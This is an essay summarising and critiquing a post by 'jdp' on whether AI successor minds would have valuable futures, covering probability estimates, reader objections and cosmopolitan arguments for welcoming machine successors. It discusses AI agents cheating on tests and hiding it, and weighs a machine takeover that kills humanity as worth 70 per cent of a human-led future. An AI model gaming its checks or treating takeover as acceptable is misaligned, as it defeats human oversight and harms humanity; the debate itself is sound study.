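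A reader asked why developers couldn't just block each form of cheating as they found it, until an agent was clever enough to hide it. jdp answered that anyone who had to check all of an agent's work would gain little by using it. Another reader disagreed and suggested checks that take less work, such as never letting one agent write both a program and its tests. Companies don't rely on a single employee's honesty either. If checks like these work well enough, useful agents could arrive before anyone has solved wireheading.

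The estimate for active learning is based on agents that play *Minecraft* and choose what to learn next. jdp thinks it matters more that minds don't feel trapped than that they believe they have free will.

All these estimates rest on the observation that neural networks trained on data about the same world tend to represent it in similar ways, which makes them less alien than Yudkowsky feared. Readers objected that developers increasingly train models by rewarding results, which may weaken the resemblance, and jdp agreed. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar goals, since a paperclip maximizer and a poet could represent a sunset in much the same way but value different things.

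### Multiplying the answers

In a section called "Multiply", jdp combines the six counted probabilities:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

The list is incomplete, so jdp lowers this to about one third. He then multiplies the chances of failure, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, and gets a probability of about 4 in 10 million that the future contains nothing of value. He advises taking these numbers seriously but not literally.

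A reader found a mistake in the second calculation. If there are no separate minds, they certainly can't care about each other, so the factor of 0.01 should be 1. This raises the answer to 1 in 25,000.

A bigger problem is that multiplying works only if the answers are independent, or if each probability already takes the earlier answers into account. The post gives a reason to doubt that they are independent. A design that relies heavily on search is less likely to be conscious and presumably more likely to find ways to cheat. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that successors have such a design. With that design, consciousness and avoiding wireheading each have a probability of 0.2, while separate minds, boredom and active learning each have 0.7. With any other design, all five have a probability of 0.95. Averaged over both cases, these invented numbers match jdp's estimates exactly.

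| Assumption | Everything goes right | Everything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 46% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Two possible designs | 62% | about 1 in 290 |
| Any connection between the answers | 30% to 79% | 0 to 10% |

The connection makes the best result more likely and the worst result nearly a hundred times more likely. As the last row shows, the separate estimates are compatible with a 10 per cent chance that everything goes wrong, which jdp would not call negligible.

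Another reader objected that if losing any one part of value ruins the future, as *Value is Fragile* suggests of several parts, the post should have calculated the chance that at least one goes wrong. That chance is 54 per cent on jdp's figures. The reader didn't believe value was that fragile, though, and thought that trillions of identical beings repeating one blissful experience would at least be better than nothing.

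The most damaging reply was that a paperclip maximizer could have every property on jdp's list. A group of conscious, cooperating machines could avoid loops, keep learning and insist on real paperclips, and still want nothing but paperclips. The list describes how a mind works more than what it wants. Whether these machines would have good lives depends on whether they enjoyed what they were doing, and on whether one thinks enjoyment is enough.

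### The case for welcoming strangers

Cosmopolitans in this debate think it could be enough for future minds to find value in their own goals. *Value is Fragile* includes an imaginary speaker who is happy for the future to belong to such agents, even if they are nothing like us, and who regards any other attitude as bigotry. The British cosmologist Martin Rees discusses a similar view in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. He believes humanity is just a stepping stone between Darwinian life and something new.

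Cosmopolitans can argue from ordinary human sympathy, without claiming that all standards are equally good. Parents who can't stand football may still be delighted by their daughter's enjoyment of it. If sympathy works this way between people, there is no obvious reason it shouldn't extend to machines. By our own present standard, then, a galaxy of conscious beings who love something we find pointless would contain a great deal of value.

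They can also point out that humans will change. People from the year 1500 would find much of our society offensive, as jdp notes, and our own descendants may be just as strange to us. Someone who would still wish those descendants well can't reject machines merely for being strange.

jdp estimates that a future led by machines that had learned from human culture and had a humanlike temperament would be worth 70 per cent as much as one led by humans, even if the machines had killed us to get it. In the post, jdp calls deliberately bringing this about an atrocity, but compares a 10 per cent risk of such a takeover with a 15 per cent risk that a long pause in AI development ends in a nuclear war that permanently destroys industrial civilisation. If a human-led future counts as 1 and a ruined one as roughly 0, risking the takeover is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 and risking the war is worth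 0.85. Risking a takeover by paperclip maximizers would still be worth 0.90, yet jdp would rather risk the war in that case, so expected value can't be all that guides the choice.

A reader thought 70 per cent was at least ten times too high. For example, successors could share all our values except happiness and fill the universe with lives that are varied and meaningful but permanently miserable. The cosmopolitan can agree that this would be terrible, since sympathy is no reason to welcome beings who suffer.

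*In Praise of Boredom* imagines two kinds of aliens who respond to repetition differently from us. The first play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for ever, while unconscious machines search for a better one. The second get bored much more easily than we do. They might look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest of us, and to us they would seem too restless to get good at anything. Humans and aliens would find each other's civilisations worth visiting only if the aliens' boredom resembled ours. Yudkowsky suggests that this resemblance is part of what separates aliens we could get along with from aliens there would be no point in approaching.

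But if the aliens playing their video game are conscious and happy, our boredom at the thought of them is weak evidence of how good their lives are for them. Yudkowsky can reply that we are judging which future to bring about, and that one with more variety would be much better. That seems right if we have the choice, but it doesn't make the aliens' future nearly worthless.

Cosmopolitans can say much less for the future that Yudkowsky and Soares actually expect. In *Losing the Future*, they describe a region ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now, where machines have enclosed every star to collect its energy and nobody is happy about it. They think there may be nothing conscious there. If so, sympathy can't give the place any value, because there is nobody to sympathise with.

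Rees's condition, that the successors be conscious, is therefore the important one, but it is very hard to check because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. A machine that had learned from human writing could describe joy convincingly without feeling any. If people let such a machine replace humanity because they wrongly believed it was conscious, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake.
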